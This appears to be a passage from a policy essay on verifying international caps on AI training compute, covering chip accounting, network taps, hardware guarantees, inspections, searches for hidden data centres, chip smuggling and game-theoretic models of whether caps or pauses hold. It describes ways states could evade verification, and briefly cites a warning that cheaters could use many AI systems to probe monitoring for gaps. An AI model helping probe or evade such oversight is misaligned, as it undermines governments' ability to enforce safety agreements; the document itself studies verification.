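| Power meters and similar sensors | How hard the chips are working | A forbidden run disguised to draw power like a lawful one | Meters yes, reliable analysis no |
| Network taps | What data passes between machines | Work on links without a tap | Pilot projects |
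| Training records and rerun samples | Recorded work took place as declared | Work missing from the records | Pilot projects |
| Security features in chips | Which code and model a chip ran | Any work on a chip whose security the owner has broken | Commercial versions, unproven against a state |
| Inspectors, interviews and whistleblowers | What staff are doing and why | A secret that a few loyal people keep | Yes |
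| National intelligence | Activity that inspectors do not see | Hard to know | Yes |

### Accounting for every hour of chip time

Inspectors first visit the data centre, count the chips and install cameras so that none can be removed unnoticed. This needs no new technology. Scher and Thiergart warn that several sites with perhaps 5,000 chips each could train a model together, so inspectors may have to watch fairly small sites too.

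Inspectors can use the chip count to calculate how much computing a site could have done, then ask the operator to account for it. Ten thousand H100s running at 40 percent of full speed perform about 1.3 × 10^26 FLOP a year. If the operator can account for 97 percent, about 3.8 × 10^24 FLOP remains unexplained. That is nearly four times MIRI's limit of 10^24 but well below a limit of 10^25, and the site could not reach 10^27 in a year even if it did nothing else. To rule out a run of 10^24, the operator would have to account for more than 99 percent of the site's capacity, or more than 99.9 percent at a site ten times larger.

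A low FLOP limit therefore requires much more inspection, just as a low missile cap did on Wiesner's curve. It also requires a good estimate of the total computing the chips can do. If skilled engineers secretly get 44 percent out of chips that inspectors assume run at 40, they gain a tenth more computing, or about 1.3 × 10^25 FLOP a year, without leaving a gap in the records. Baker and colleagues list estimating the best achievable speed as an unsolved research problem.

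Power meters help show when chips are busy. It is harder to tell from power use whether the chips are training models or serving customers, because a government that wants to cheat can shape its workload to make the readings misleading. Scher and Thiergart think telling them apart could be feasible if inspectors had temporary access to the code, so that they could record what known workloads look like.

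Total compute would become harder to account for as the number of chips grew. *Plan A by AI 2040* quotes the plan as allowing the United States 5 billion H100-equivalents in 2032. At 40 percent of full speed, these would perform 10^24 operations every half second. If inspectors could not explain the work of one chip in 10,000, the unexplained chips could complete a run of 10^25 FLOP in about 14 hours. At that scale, auditors would have to know what the chips are computing as well as how many operations they perform.

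### Rerunning a sample of the work

Cankaya, in *A System Overview for Near-Term, Low-Trust AI Compute Verification*, a working draft from MIRI, argues that FLOP totals already say too little about covert AI development. He wants evidence that identifies every individual piece of work, collected without showing it to the other government. His system has four steps:

1. Network taps copy the data that passes between machines and reduce it to *hashes*, short fingerprints that change if the data changes.
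2. The inspecting government receives only the hashes. The operator keeps the data.
3. Later, the inspecting government picks some of the hashes at random, and the operator has to enter the matching data into an isolated computing cluster.
4. The cluster repeats the work, checks that the result matches, and releases only an answer in an agreed form, for example that the chips were running an approved model.

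The operator does not know which records the other side will pick, so even sparse sampling can catch extensive lying. If 1 percent of the records are false, 300 random checks have a 95 percent chance of finding at least one. If one record in 1,000 is false, the chance is 26 percent. Sampling cannot detect work that leaves no record, so the inventory and the accounting of chip time have to come first.

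What the taps can detect also depends on where they are placed. In *The Fundamentals and Feasibility of Secure Network Taps*, Cankaya estimates that taps between a data centre and the outside world would cost less than 0.01 percent as much as the site. These could reveal a model being copied out of the building, or a training run shared with another site. Detecting a run that stays inside one building would require taps on the much heavier traffic between the chips, which Cankaya considers harder.

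Training across several sites is also hard to monitor with the taps. A reply in the LessWrong discussion of the draft, *A system overview for near term low trust AI compute*, concedes that the traffic is enormous and the links between sites are hard to secure. The reply predicts that the problem will fade because future data centres will be large enough to train a model alone. That may be true of companies that aren't hiding their training, but Scher and Thiergart expect a government that breaks a ban to spread its run over many sites.

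Repeating the work requires computers that both governments trust not to leak it, which Scher and Thiergart call a tall order. It can also produce false alarms, because the same calculation can give slightly different results on different machines and a cosmic ray can flip a bit. Cankaya expects millions of checks a day, and even at one million, an error rate of one in a million would lead to one false accusation a day on average.

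If both sides get used to dismissing such mismatches, a cheater can blame a malfunction, much as critics feared Iran would blame a late shipment for its excess uranium. Cankaya therefore wants an agreed procedure in which each unexplained mismatch leads to fuller disclosure until it is clear whether the cause was error or deliberate evasion. Nobody has yet worked out such a procedure, and he asks readers of his draft for help.

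### Chips that both sides would have to trust

Hardware built into or attached to AI chips could also monitor and report how they are used. Some AI chips already have features that allow only approved code to run or that hide data from the machine's owner. Flexible hardware-enabled guarantees (*FlexHEGs*) would add a secure processor next to each AI chip and a protective case around them. The processor would check what the chip was doing and could control which other chips it worked with, and the case would disable the chip if anyone tampered with it. In November 2024, Scher and Thiergart estimated that developers could design and test one version in less than two years and then fit it to existing chips.

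Building such a device is easier than persuading a rival to rely on it. Aarne and Petrie, in *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees*, doubt that commercial designs are secure enough, partly because chip companies rush their products to market. A government would also fear that the other side had built in a hidden weakness. Aarne and Petrie suggest that each bloc supply its own security processor for every device, and that the device lock itself if the two processors disagree. Each bloc could also supply its own protective case, with one case inside the other.

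They would also pick one finished device in 1,000 to examine closely. This would have a 63 percent chance of catching a batch of 1,000 compromised devices and would almost certainly catch 10,000, but it would have only a 5 percent chance of catching 50. The check would therefore work quite well against a secret training run, which needs many compromised devices, but poorly against smuggling a trained model out of the system, which might take only one.

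In Cankaya's system, each government distrusts any processor it did not make, even after an inspection. The system relies on simple devices, duplicate calculations and guards who watch the equipment, rather than on chips that both sides trust. If he is right, the quickest technical route still needs people inside the data centre.

### Inspectors, interviews and whistleblowers

On-site inspection is the oldest verification method and the most popular. Koopmanschap and Barten compare eight texts, and seven of them include on-site inspectors. The exception is Aguirre, who relies on cryptographic proofs of training, advance approval and controls built into the hardware. Only three of the texts include rerunning declared work.

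Inspectors can ask engineers what a job is for, check the answers against documents and code, and interview team members separately. Scher and Thiergart expect interviews and whistleblower programmes to be effective. Baker and colleagues are more cautious, because success depends on how many people know about a violation and how loyal they are, and because a government can intimidate its own citizens. As with hidden bombs, a violation is easier to conceal when fewer people know about it, and AI systems may reduce that number by taking over much of the engineering. If each person who knows about a forbidden run independently has a 2 percent chance of exposing it, cutting their number from 50 to five lowers the chance of exposure from 64 percent to 10 percent.

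If these checks leave doubts, inspectors can have the chips switched off and confirm that they stay off. Koopmanschap and Barten regard complete shutdown as reliable even if every method of checking a running chip fails. This is the form of ban that is simple to verify, but it gives up the ordinary use of AI that MIRI's draft tries to protect.

### Whether inspectors would be enough today

On 28 July 2026 more than a thousand employees of leading AI companies urged the US government to support international work on tools for deliberately pacing automated AI development. A week later *An International AI Slowdown Is Ready Whenever Politicians Are* (Choussat and Khoja, 2026) argued that governments did not need to wait for new tools. Its proposal, *Whole-Lab Inspection*, would place American and Chinese inspectors inside the other country's leading AI companies. The inspectors would have broad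 physical access and could read, but not change, internal messages, work logs, code and records of chip use.

According to Choussat and Khoja, most AI companies already record employees' screens and keystrokes and log every computing job. Inspectors could start by checking whether the largest computing jobs were part of an attempt to make AI improve itself. They could also limit how long AI systems work unsupervised, or compare a model's abilities before and after further training. A FLOP limit does not cover any of these measures. Scher and Thiergart had already concluded that more access can often make up for missing technology, given enough political will.

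Inspections could expose the secrets of companies and armies. Choussat and Khoja answer that the secrets are leaking anyway, since employees change jobs and publish research, and a determined government can bribe staff or break into the network. This is only partly convincing, because theft takes time, may fail and may yield only fragments, whereas an inspector could read the current code on the first day. The side that is ahead would also lose more. Scher and colleagues list the loss of America's lead and the leaking of sensitive information among the drawbacks of their own draft, and Astral Codex Ten suggests that China might welcome an agreement partly because an enforced tie would suit the country that is behind.

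Choussat and Khoja also argue that if Russians and Americans could count each other's warheads, inspectors can certainly check work logs. But New START let the hosts cover the objects that inspectors counted, and the Americans at Votkinsk had to stay outside the plant. Both arrangements kept inspectors away from weapon designs, and reading a laboratory's code is closer to reading those designs than to counting warheads.

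To keep a forbidden project out of the company's logs, a government would have to either leave thousands of chips out of the accounts for weeks while foreign inspectors walked around the building, or run the project somewhere else. Whole-Lab Inspection looks strong against the first option, but it depends on inspectors finding undeclared chips to counter the second.

Other researchers want to avoid such exposure. *AI Verification is needed for the US & China to pace AI development*, from the hardware engineering firm Amodo, proposes checking a few narrow claims, such as that a group of chips is only serving customers, while weights and training data stay hidden. Amodo is building a pilot on a rack of Nvidia H200 chips that combines network taps with repeated calculations. Lucid Computing, a startup, runs a test site with racks of H100 servers where a government-funded team tries to defeat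 the checks. That team controls the test plan and publishes its findings, including failures.

Lucid's arrangement should make its results more credible than a company's own demonstration. But the article, in which the two developers describe their own work, reports no results from either project. Even results from a few racks would be weak evidence about a site with 100,000 chips whose owner wants the checks to fail. Choussat and Khoja agree that privacy-preserving tools are not yet robust, because a government might extract a chip's secret keys or flip its bits with a laser. Baker and colleagues also expect states to be able to get around the technical layers until research makes substantial progress.

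Estimates differ on how long that will take. Astral Codex Ten says the monitoring technology for Plan A would need one to two years, though its author recently recommended grants to organizations developing it. Scher and Thiergart say only that most methods need years of research. Noahpinion's *23 low-regret recommendations for AI policy* includes speeding up that research. Doing so makes sense whichever estimate is right, because inspectors could start work while engineers finish the devices.

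Plan A's supporters would accept much more openness. According to *Five counterintuitive insights from Plan A*, a central regulator would either have to keep relevant information secret or go without it and set only coarse rules, such as compute caps. If research were public, each country's regulators could see the other's rules and negotiate until they matched. Companies would also have less reason to race, because competitors could quickly copy any advance. That appeals to governments that want a slowdown, but companies would probably resist it even more than they would resist foreign inspectors, because it removes the reward they now work for.

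Speed is a problem for both approaches. Forethought's *Plan A's problem with dry tinder* considers a scheme in which other countries would destroy a violator's computers, and warns that detection that takes several days could be too slow if AI systems were already improving themselves. It adds that reliable detection would be especially hard if cheaters could use millions of AI systems to look for gaps in the monitoring, and proposes safeguards in AI systems worldwide to block such searches. Cankaya's random checks happen after the work is done. On-site inspectors might notice a violation sooner, but Whole-Lab Inspection does not require giving them control of the company's machines, so their governments would still have to act on the warning.

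Wiesner advised starting with a missile limit that modest inspection could support, then lowering it as inspectors gained experience. For AI, that would mean starting with inspectors and a high FLOP limit, then lowering the limit as verification technology matured. A high initial limit on missiles was safe, even if it achieved little, because both sides could still retaliate. However, a high limit on training could permit the kind of model that the agreement is supposed to prevent. MIRI set its limit as low as 10^24 FLOP because nobody knows how much training would produce a dangerous model.

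## Finding undeclared AI compute

Inspections at declared data centres can't reveal what a government does with chips it keeps elsewhere. Koopmanschap and Barten divide the enforcement of an AI agreement into three tasks: preventing banned uses of monitored chips, bringing new chips under monitoring, and finding existing undeclared chips. They expect the search for undeclared chips to fail first as the training limit falls, because the limit can then be exceeded at smaller sites, which are harder to find. Sites of about 10,000 H100-equivalents are mostly detectable if nobody is hiding them, but monitors can't rule out sites of 10,000 to 100,000 that a government is hiding.

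### Why small data centres look like other buildings

Almost all the electricity a chip uses turns into heat, which the building has to get rid of. A site with 10,000 H100s draws about 10 megawatts (MW) but fits into roughly 2,000 square metres. Operators cool sites that powerful with rows of cooling towers or large water-cooled chillers, which are economical only above 5 to 10 MW. In the United States, 43 percent of commercial buildings larger than 18,500 square metres have a cooling tower, compared with 3 percent of smaller ones. A row of towers next to a 2,000-square-metre building therefore stands out in a satellite image.

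| H100-equivalents | Power | Typical cooling | What else looks like this |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 10 MW | Cooling towers or large water-cooled chillers | Few buildings of the same size |
| 1,000 | 1 MW | Air-cooled chillers on the roof or the ground | Hospitals, hotels, supermarkets |
| 100 | 0.1 MW | Ordinary outdoor air-conditioning units | 43 percent of American commercial buildings |

Electricity records are also better for finding large data centres than small ones. A data centre draws nearly constant power day and night, while most commercial buildings use much less at night. Koopmanschap and Barten cite an estimate of 335 to 1,325 data centres above 10 MW worldwide, which is probably too low. Cryptocurrency mines, smelters and paper mills also draw steady power on that scale, but investigators could still check all these sites. Millions of American businesses, however, each use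 about as much power as a 0.1 MW data centre. Investigators would also need the electricity companies' cooperation, and a government could stay out of their records by generating its own power.

Other methods have narrower uses. Aircraft can take sharper pictures than satellites, but they need permission to fly over the country. Intercepting internet traffic reveals little, since the heavy traffic of a training run stays inside the building. Ground sensors can pick up the vibration of cooling machinery, even underground, but someone must first decide where to put them.

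The 10 MW figure rests on one open study, in which Joshua Clymer tested a program that recognizes data centres. According to Koopmanschap and Barten, the program found every site above 10 MW in his sample and missed all four below it (0.5, 0.5, 1.2 and 3.2 MW). Four misses are weak evidence about small sites in general, and the sample had no sites between 3.2 and 10 MW. Intelligence agencies may be able to find sites smaller than 10 MW, but a government might hide larger ones by disguising their cooling equipment. Koopmanschap and Barten acknowledge that they have not studied concealment closely.

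Hidden sites are rare, so most alarms in a search of a whole country would be false, but a second method can rule out many of them. Suppose satellite analysis of 100,000 buildings flags all ten hidden data centres and about 1,000 ordinary buildings. If electricity records independently clear 99 percent of the false leads, only about ten false leads remain. This works only if both methods can detect the hidden sites. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* treats satellite images as a supplement to its main layers of verification.

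Satellites detect signs of heat, but the amount of computing behind that heat depends on the chips. *Huawei Horinger*, an entry in the research group Epoch AI's data centre directory, describes a site in Inner Mongolia with about 81,000 H100-equivalents and 170 MW of computing equipment. At that efficiency, a hidden site with 10,000 H100-equivalents would draw about 21 MW, twice as much as one using H100s. Newer American chips need less power for the same computing. Nvidia claims that its Rubin design delivers 5.4 times the performance per megawatt of its previous one, so a site can hold much more computing power while staying below 10 MW.

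### Counting chips from the factory

*Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* recommends tracking chips from the factory instead of relying on searches for secret data centres. Very few companies could make an unrecorded chip. TSMC in Taiwan makes almost all advanced processors, ASML in the Netherlands is the only supplier of the most advanced machines for printing them, and SK Hynix, Samsung and Micron dominate the special memory they need. Inspectors could record each chip at the factory and follow it to a declared site.

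If chip tracking worked from the day an agreement began, only chips made before then could be unaccounted for. Governments would then have to search for hidden stocks once, instead of indefinitely. If tracking failed, they could halt chip production. Koopmanschap and Barten think a secret factory for leading AI chips is infeasible today, though this would change if less advanced chips became good enough to break the limit.

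Inspectors could also compare the number of chips with the supply of parts. Epoch AI's *AI chip components documentation* uses public estimates to calculate how much memory, packaging and silicon the reported chip sales should have used, and compares this with what suppliers made. A company that secretly produced extra chips would also have to hide its purchases of memory.

Outsiders can identify the corporate owners of most AI chips without inspections, according to the best public count. Koopmanschap and Barten use Epoch AI figures in which 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million AI chips have a known corporate owner. Of the other 4.5 million, 1.12 million are in the category for China and 3.36 million belong to smaller companies or unknown owners. Koopmanschap and Barten expect that more work could trace most of these, leaving around a million unaccounted for, which they treat as a rough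 upper bound on the largest hidden cluster.

The paper presents these figures as numbers of chips, but they are probably H100-equivalents. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners Explorer* (2026) puts Google's holdings at about 5 million H100-equivalents, roughly a quarter of the world's total, which implies a total of about 20 million.

That upper bound is not very secure. Epoch AI's *Changelog* (2026) reports an error in April that had inflated the category of other owners by about a million H100-equivalents, because Epoch had not properly subtracted Oracle's chips. The error was as large as Koopmanschap and Barten's whole allowance for missing chips. Most ranges in Epoch AI's *AI Chip Sales* also span about a factor of two. Inspectors with access to company records should do much better, since they could count individual chips, whereas plutonium accountants have to estimate how much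 went into waste.

A chip can also have a known owner but an unknown location. The sites in Epoch AI's catalogue of large data centres hold only about 15 percent of the world's AI chips, and a company could hide some of the chips it is known to have bought. Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) cites press reports that the Singaporean cloud company Megaspeed imported at least 136,000 Nvidia processors, but that Nvidia could account for only about 86,000 at Megaspeed's sites. A bound based on unknown owners would leave out the remaining 50,000, because their buyer is known.

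The count also goes out of date quickly. It describes the end of 2025, and Epoch AI expects Nvidia to produce another 23 million H100-equivalents in 2026, more than the earlier stock. Epoch AI's *AI chips* adds 2 million from third-quarter shipments of Google's processors. If the untraceable share stays at about 5 percent, the missing million will grow to more than two million.

### Smuggling and Chinese production

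American export controls are a real-world test of how well a government can track chips. The United States restricted sales of advanced AI chips to China in October 2022 and tightened the rules a year later. Epoch AI estimates that smugglers had brought 660,000 H100-equivalents into China by the end of 2025, with a 90 percent range of 290,000 to 1.6 million. The central estimate would be about a third of all the AI computing power in China.

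Epoch AI made this estimate in two ways. The first started from court cases and news investigations, which cover the alleged diversion of nearly 300,000 H100-equivalents. In the largest case, American prosecutors accuse employees of the server maker Supermicro of diverting $2.5 billion worth of servers through another company, though the indictment specifies only $510 million worth that reached China. Epoch AI reduced the 300,000 to allow for false allegations and for chips that never arrived, then assumed that the remainder was about a quarter of all diversion, which gave a total of about 530,000. The second method multiplied the estimated number of sellers in China by how much each sells, which gave about 700,000.

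The similarity of the two results is only mildly reassuring. The assumed detection rate comes partly from studies of tax evasion and corporate fraud, and the number of chips per seller could be anywhere from about 200 to 12,000 a year. ChinaTalk, a newsletter on Chinese technology, estimated 452,000 H100-equivalents by the end of 2025. The three estimates are not independent, because ChinaTalk started from an estimate for 2024 by the Center for a New American Security, a Washington research institute, and that estimate also influenced Epoch AI's second method.

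Trade records provide separate evidence. Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI* reports that China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024 and 2025, while Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of exports to China. Smuggling could explain the gap of more than $3 billion. C4ADS (2026), an American group that investigates illicit trade, used Chinese government records to identify direct purchases by universities and research institutes as another likely route.

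Smuggled chips should be easier to find under an agreement that China had joined than under export controls imposed against its wishes. Reselling them is legal in China, so sellers can advertise, and the Chinese government could find their customers far more easily than American investigators can. But if the government decided to cheat, it could leave hundreds of thousands of these chips out of its declaration. It would still have to gather them from the buyers, and one seller told the *New York Times* that companies bought 200 or 300 at a time.

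China also makes its own chips. Epoch AI estimates that Huawei, the leading Chinese designer, made 800,000 in 2025 and will make 1.5 million in 2026. Because they are much weaker than Nvidia's, the 1.5 million amount to only 880,000 H100-equivalents, less than 4 percent of Nvidia's output. A memory shortage is limiting Huawei's production, and much of its earlier production used foreign memory and processors that it had stockpiled or smuggled. If it had to rely on Chinese memory alone, its output could stay at around 1 percent of Nvidia's through 2028.

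Huawei's chip production matters more for hiding chips than for competing with Nvidia. A little over 1 percent of its 2026 output would fill a secret site of 10,000 H100-equivalents. Because Huawei's newer chips rely mostly on Chinese factories, records from Taiwan and South Korea would not reveal the diversion. A factory might also report the missing chips as defective, so inspectors would need to examine the rejects too. China would have even more reason to worry about the United States, because the same site would take less than 0.05 percent of Nvidia's output.

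### What a hidden site could train

How dangerous a hidden site is depends on how long it needs to break the training limit. If each chip performs 4 × 10^14 useful operations a second, about 40 percent of an H100's full speed, the times are:

| Hidden chips | 10^24 FLOP | 10^25 FLOP | 10^26 FLOP | 10^27 FLOP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 29 days | 290 days | 8 years | 79 years |
| 10,000 | 3 days | 29 days | 290 days | 8 years |
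| 100,000 | 7 hours | 3 days | 29 days | 290 days |

These times could fall by up to half if the cheater trains with less precise 8-bit numbers, which an H100 can process twice as fast. Epoch AI says major AI laboratories already do this.

A higher limit gives investigators more time to find an undeclared site before it reaches the limit. Suppose they have a 10 percent chance each month of finding a working site with 10,000 chips. Their chance of finding it in time is about 1 percent for a limit of 10^24 FLOP, 10 percent for 10^25, 63 percent for 10^26 and nearly 100 percent for 10^27. They could also find it while the government is still collecting chips and fitting out the building, but the chance of that is the same under any limit.

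A higher limit also reduces what a cheater gains from hidden chips, just as hidden missiles matter much less when the lawful stock is large. In a year, 10,000 hidden chips can do about 130 times as much computing as MIRI's limit allows for a single run, but only an eighth of what a limit of 10^27 would allow.

However, a high limit permits more capable AI systems. Epoch AI has listed xAI's Grok 4, at about 5 × 10^26 FLOP, as the largest known training run. A limit of 10^27 FLOP would be fairly easy to police, but it would allow a run twice that size and so do little to restrain developers at that level. A limit of 10^24 FLOP would stop frontier training at declared sites, but one undetected site could exceed it within days.

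On present evidence, the lowest limit that searches could plausibly support is around 10^26 FLOP. A hidden site of 10,000 chips would need most of a year to use that much compute. A site of 100,000 would need only a month, but it would draw about 100 MW, and Koopmanschap and Barten consider it difficult to conceal. Verifying a lower limit would have to rely mainly on tracking chips and on informants. A lower limit may still be justified if models trained with 10^26 FLOP are dangerous. Hidden chips will also achieve more under any limit as training methods improve.

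### Training across many sites

A government could divide the chips among many smaller buildings instead of putting them in a single 100 MW one. Twenty sites with 5,000 H100s each would draw about 5 MW per site, half the level at which Clymer's program worked reliably. Together they could reach 10^27 FLOP in 290 days if the distance between sites didn't slow the computation, or in about 390 days if it wasted a quarter of the computing.

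Public examples show that distributed training works, but the best-known ones used either large sites or little compute. Google trained the largest of its first Gemini models, released in 2023, across several of its own data centres. In 2024 the startup Prime Intellect trained INTELLECT-1, a model with 10 billion weights, on machines spread over three continents. Training on a trillion *tokens* (words or parts of words) required about 6 × 10^22 FLOP, by the usual rule of six operations per weight for each token. That is 6 percent of MIRI's limit. Others have probably completed larger distributed runs since, and a government could connect its sites with better links than the public internet. Even so, INTELLECT-1 is weak evidence that small sites could complete a run a thousand times larger.

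Distributed training is still a serious problem for any agreement that monitors only large facilities. If sites below 10,000 H100-equivalents don't have to be declared, all twenty sites in the example are lawful until someone shows that they are working together, so finding one of them doesn't prove a violation. MIRI's much lower threshold of 16 H100-equivalents closes most of this gap, but a cluster of 100 fits in a shipping container with ordinary air conditioning.

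If governments had to declare every AI chip, whatever the size of the building, a single undeclared site would prove a violation. A cheater with twenty sites needs more landlords, engineers and network connections than a cheater with one. If each site has an independent 5 percent chance of discovery, investigators have a 64 percent chance of finding at least one of the twenty. A register of these declarations could cover specialized AI chips because few factories make them. Koopmanschap and Barten leave consumer graphics cards out of their analysis. If those cards became useful for distributed training, a complete register would have to include hardware in millions of homes.

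## Whether a cap on AI training compute would hold over time

A country with ten surviving missiles can deter an attacker that has secretly built several hundred extra ones. AI offers no obvious equivalent, because owning a weaker model doesn't stop a rival from using a stronger one. The closest substitute is to restart training before the rival's lead becomes decisive. A cap that leaves both countries with chips, data centres and research teams makes a quick restart possible, so it can tolerate some cheating, though less than a nuclear cap can. How much it can tolerate depends on whether the cheater's lead grows after the restart. A three-month lead stays at three months if both countries advance at the same speed, but it grows if better models speed up AI research, because the cheater has the better models.

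### What cheating adds to the chance of winning

Aarne and Petrie (2025), in *Part III*, of their report on hardware guarantees, judge an agreement by how much the first country to break it would improve its chance of winning the AI race. In their model, keeping the agreement is worth 1 to each country and winning the race is worth W. Losing the race and suffering a catastrophe are both worth nothing. If an unrestricted race ends in catastrophe with probability d, and the first defector would otherwise win with probability q, neither country gains by defecting as long as

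W × (1 − d) × q < 1.

Aarne and Petrie suggest 1.5 for W, which represents how badly governments want to win, and 10 percent for d, the chance of catastrophe. The agreement then holds if the first defector would have less than a 74 percent chance of winning. Two equal rivals would each have a 50 percent chance in an ordinary race, so cheating would have to add 24 percentage points to be worthwhile. If W is 2, the threshold falls to 56 percent and a gain of six points is enough. Changing d matters less, since with W at 1.5, a government that puts the chance of catastrophe at 2 percent instead of 10 would still need a 68 percent chance of winning to defect. The result therefore depends mostly on W, which nobody can measure.

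The model also makes agreements look more stable than they are, because it treats defeat by a rival as no better than a catastrophe. If losing the race were worth 0.4, the limit would fall from 74 to 65 percent. When d exceeds a third, the model implies that a country would not defect even if it were certain to win a race that ended safely. Aarne and Petrie call such conclusions unrealistic, because a country that far ahead could slow down and make the race safer.

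A country that is already ahead has less reason to sign. If it has an 80 percent chance of winning and W is 1.5, it prefers the agreement only if it puts the chance of a race ending in catastrophe above about 17 percent. At 10 percent, it would expect 1.08 from racing and 1 from the agreement, so a modest concession from the other side could persuade it to join.

The same test applies to enforcement. Governments could build chips that block forbidden work, or they could leave chips unrestricted and only verify how they are used. With locked chips, a government that secretly learned to break the lock could race ahead while its rival's chips were still locked. Under verification alone, the rival could resume the forbidden work as soon as it detected the violation. Aarne and Petrie therefore expect verification to be more stable, although it would leave both countries with large numbers of unrestricted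 chips ready for a dangerous race if the agreement collapsed. They would prefer locked chips if a few hours of cheating could be decisive, which they considered implausible in 2025.

### Whether monitoring could cause a final sprint

Fear of catastrophe may do less to hold an agreement together than Aarne and Petrie's model implies. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (Tan, 2026) considers two countries already racing to deploy an AI system as capable as people at every mental task. Suppose winning is worth 100, deploying the system costs 10, and a hurried system has a 70 percent chance of being safe. If it isn't safe, both countries lose 300. On average, the first to deploy gets 70 − 90 − 10, or −30, and the other gets −90. Each would rather go first, even at an expected loss. If the disaster is ten times worse, the two results are −840 and −900, and the advantage of going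 first is still 60.

The disaster cancels out because Tan compares going first only with letting the rival go first. If both countries wait, each gets zero, which is better than −30, so restraint can still be rational if each believes the other will wait. Tan contrasts this model with one by Abraham, Kavner and Moon, in which the countries choose before the race begins and can settle on mutual restraint if the danger is large enough.

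While neither side is close to a usable system, monitoring can help each believe that the other will wait. Tan expects it to have the opposite effect later. Even after years of reassuring reports, a country that learns its rival is about to deploy may rush out an unsafe system of its own to avoid total defeat.

Tan proposes sharing the prize. In the example above, guaranteeing the second country 43 percent of it would remove the advantage of going first. But a country that has won may have little reason to keep its promise. Aarne and Petrie suggest using secured chips to give rivals access to leading models that the developer could not later withdraw. That would be more credible than a promise to share the prize, but both sides would have to trust the chips.

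### How the response window shrinks during a pause

*Agreements Have a Clock* (Gan, 2026) examines a mutual pause in AI development instead of a FLOP cap. Both countries stop trying to make their models more capable but continue safety research. One country is six months behind and would need 12 months to catch up if the leader stopped, because about 81 percent of the lagging country's initial progress comes from ideas that spread from the leader, and there is less to copy as the gap closes.

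Each country values survival at 1 and full control over the outcome at another 4, which the two would share equally under an agreement or in an open race. Gan assigns a chance of catastrophe to each outcome and subtracts the cost of development or waiting:

- If both pause, each gets 0.9 × 3 − 0.2 = 2.5.
- If one advances secretly and the other fails to respond in time, the cheater gets 0.8 × 5 − 0.8 = 3.2.
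- If both race, each gets 0.6 × 3 − 0.8 = 1.0.
- A country that keeps waiting while its rival advances gets 0.8 × 1 − 0.2 = 0.6.

A country therefore gains 0.7 if it cheats successfully and loses 1.5 if it is caught, because the other country restarts and both end up racing. The general condition for deterrence then requires a detection chance of 0.7/(0.7 + 1.5), or about 32 percent. At that level, cheating brings no gain on average, but a country that tried it anyway would still have a 68 percent chance of success. Governments that regard a successful breakout as intolerable would want a much higher chance of detection. Cutting the cheater's chance of success to 10 percent would take about six times as much monitoring, which would cost each country more than three times what it gains from the agreement.

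Even the 32 percent becomes harder to achieve as the pause continues. Gan assumes that the world's computing power doubles every six months, whether or not anyone uses it for research. A secret programme that starts later has more chips, so it catches up sooner. Monitors have less time to find it and must look harder to have the same chance:

| Months into the pause | Time the follower needs to catch up | Monitoring cost for each country | Gain from the agreement before that cost |
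|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 12.0 months | 0.86 | 1.5 |
| 6 | 10.3 months | 1.01 | 1.5 |
| 12 | 8.6 months | 1.20 | 1.5 |
| 18 | 7.1 months | 1.46 | 1.5 |
| 24 | 5.74 months | 1.80 | 1.5 |

After 18.9 months, monitoring costs more than the agreement is worth and both countries would rather race, even though neither has broken the rules and the gap between their best models is the same as on the first day.

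The date of 18.9 months is not a forecast. Gan chose the values and monitoring costs for illustration, and small changes to them have large effects:

| Change to the example | Last month in which the pause can hold |
|---|---|
| None | 18.9 |
| Monitoring costs half as much | 31.8 |
| Monitoring costs twice as much | It can't start |
| Computing power doubles every three months | 10.9 |
| Restarting takes two months instead of no time | 10.9 |
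| Both countries do the same verified safety research | 25.5 |
| The follower has as much computing power as the leader | It can't start |

When Gan varies the inputs one at a time, the growth of computing power and the cost of monitoring change the date most. Plan A's pause is supposed to last five years, so on these numbers it would need much cheaper monitoring or a limit on new chips.

The model also assumes that overtaking the leader's frozen AI models is decisive. If the follower cheats from the first day of a 36-month pause and the leader does nothing until the pause ends, the follower overtakes the leader. But the leader then restarts and still reaches the most advanced level first, in month 39.6. Cheating therefore matters only if a temporary lead is valuable in itself, for example because the follower could use its better AI model against the leader before the leader regained its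 lead.

More worryingly, the pause is harder to sustain if a race is more dangerous. The game assumes a 40 percent chance of catastrophe if both countries race, but Gan's wider scenario puts it at 80 percent. At that level, the leader would rather keep waiting than respond to a violation, so the follower has no reason to fear a restart. Safety research gradually makes a race less dangerous and the threat of a restart more credible, but even then the pause can hold only between about month 6 and month 10. This is a new form of Iklé's problem, in which a government may detect cheating but still decide that responding would make things worse.

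Gan leaves out false alarms and the military secrets that monitoring exposes, both of which would make a pause harder to sustain. Better verification technology or the hope of renewing the agreement could make one easier to sustain. The model gives good reason to expect a pause to become less stable if chips accumulate, but it is little help in predicting the month when that would happen.

### How a fixed FLOP cap loses its effect

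Better training methods can weaken a FLOP cap even if nobody builds another chip. Scher and colleagues expect that by the time their agreement could take effect, a model trained with 10^24 FLOP will be more capable than one trained with the same amount today, perhaps much more. Because the rate of improvement is uncertain, the table below applies three possible rates to a cap of 10^25 FLOP over three years. A factor of 3 means that each year developers need a third as much compute as the year before to train an equally capable model.

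| Yearly improvement factor | What a run of 10^25 FLOP would then match in today's terms | Cap needed to keep ability constant | H100s needed to reach that cap in 29 days |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 2.7 × 10^26 FLOP | 3.7 × 10^23 FLOP | 370 |
| 6 | 2.2 × 10^27 FLOP | 4.6 × 10^22 FLOP | 46 |
| 16 | 4.1 × 10^28 FLOP | 2.4 × 10^21 FLOP | 3 |

Training a model of that ability in 29 days initially takes 10,000 H100s. Three years later, even at the slowest of these rates, a cheater would need only 370 H100s, which would be far harder to find by satellite.

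These calculations may overstate the problem, because a cap would prevent researchers from testing ideas in very large runs, and some improvements may help large models more than small ones. But AI systems can help find better methods. Aarne and Petrie point out that a country with more chips than its rival could use its extra chips for this research without exceeding a limit on the size of any single training run.

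Developers can also improve a model after the main training run by training it further on particular skills or letting it do more calculation before it answers. If each method had the same effect as using five times as much training compute (an invented figure), the two together would make a model lawfully trained with 10^25 FLOP perform like one trained with 2.5 × 10^26. An agreement can count the further training towards the limit, but not the calculation behind each answer, which happens when customers use the model. Models trained before the agreement would also benefit, so even a ban on new training runs would not stop AI from improving.

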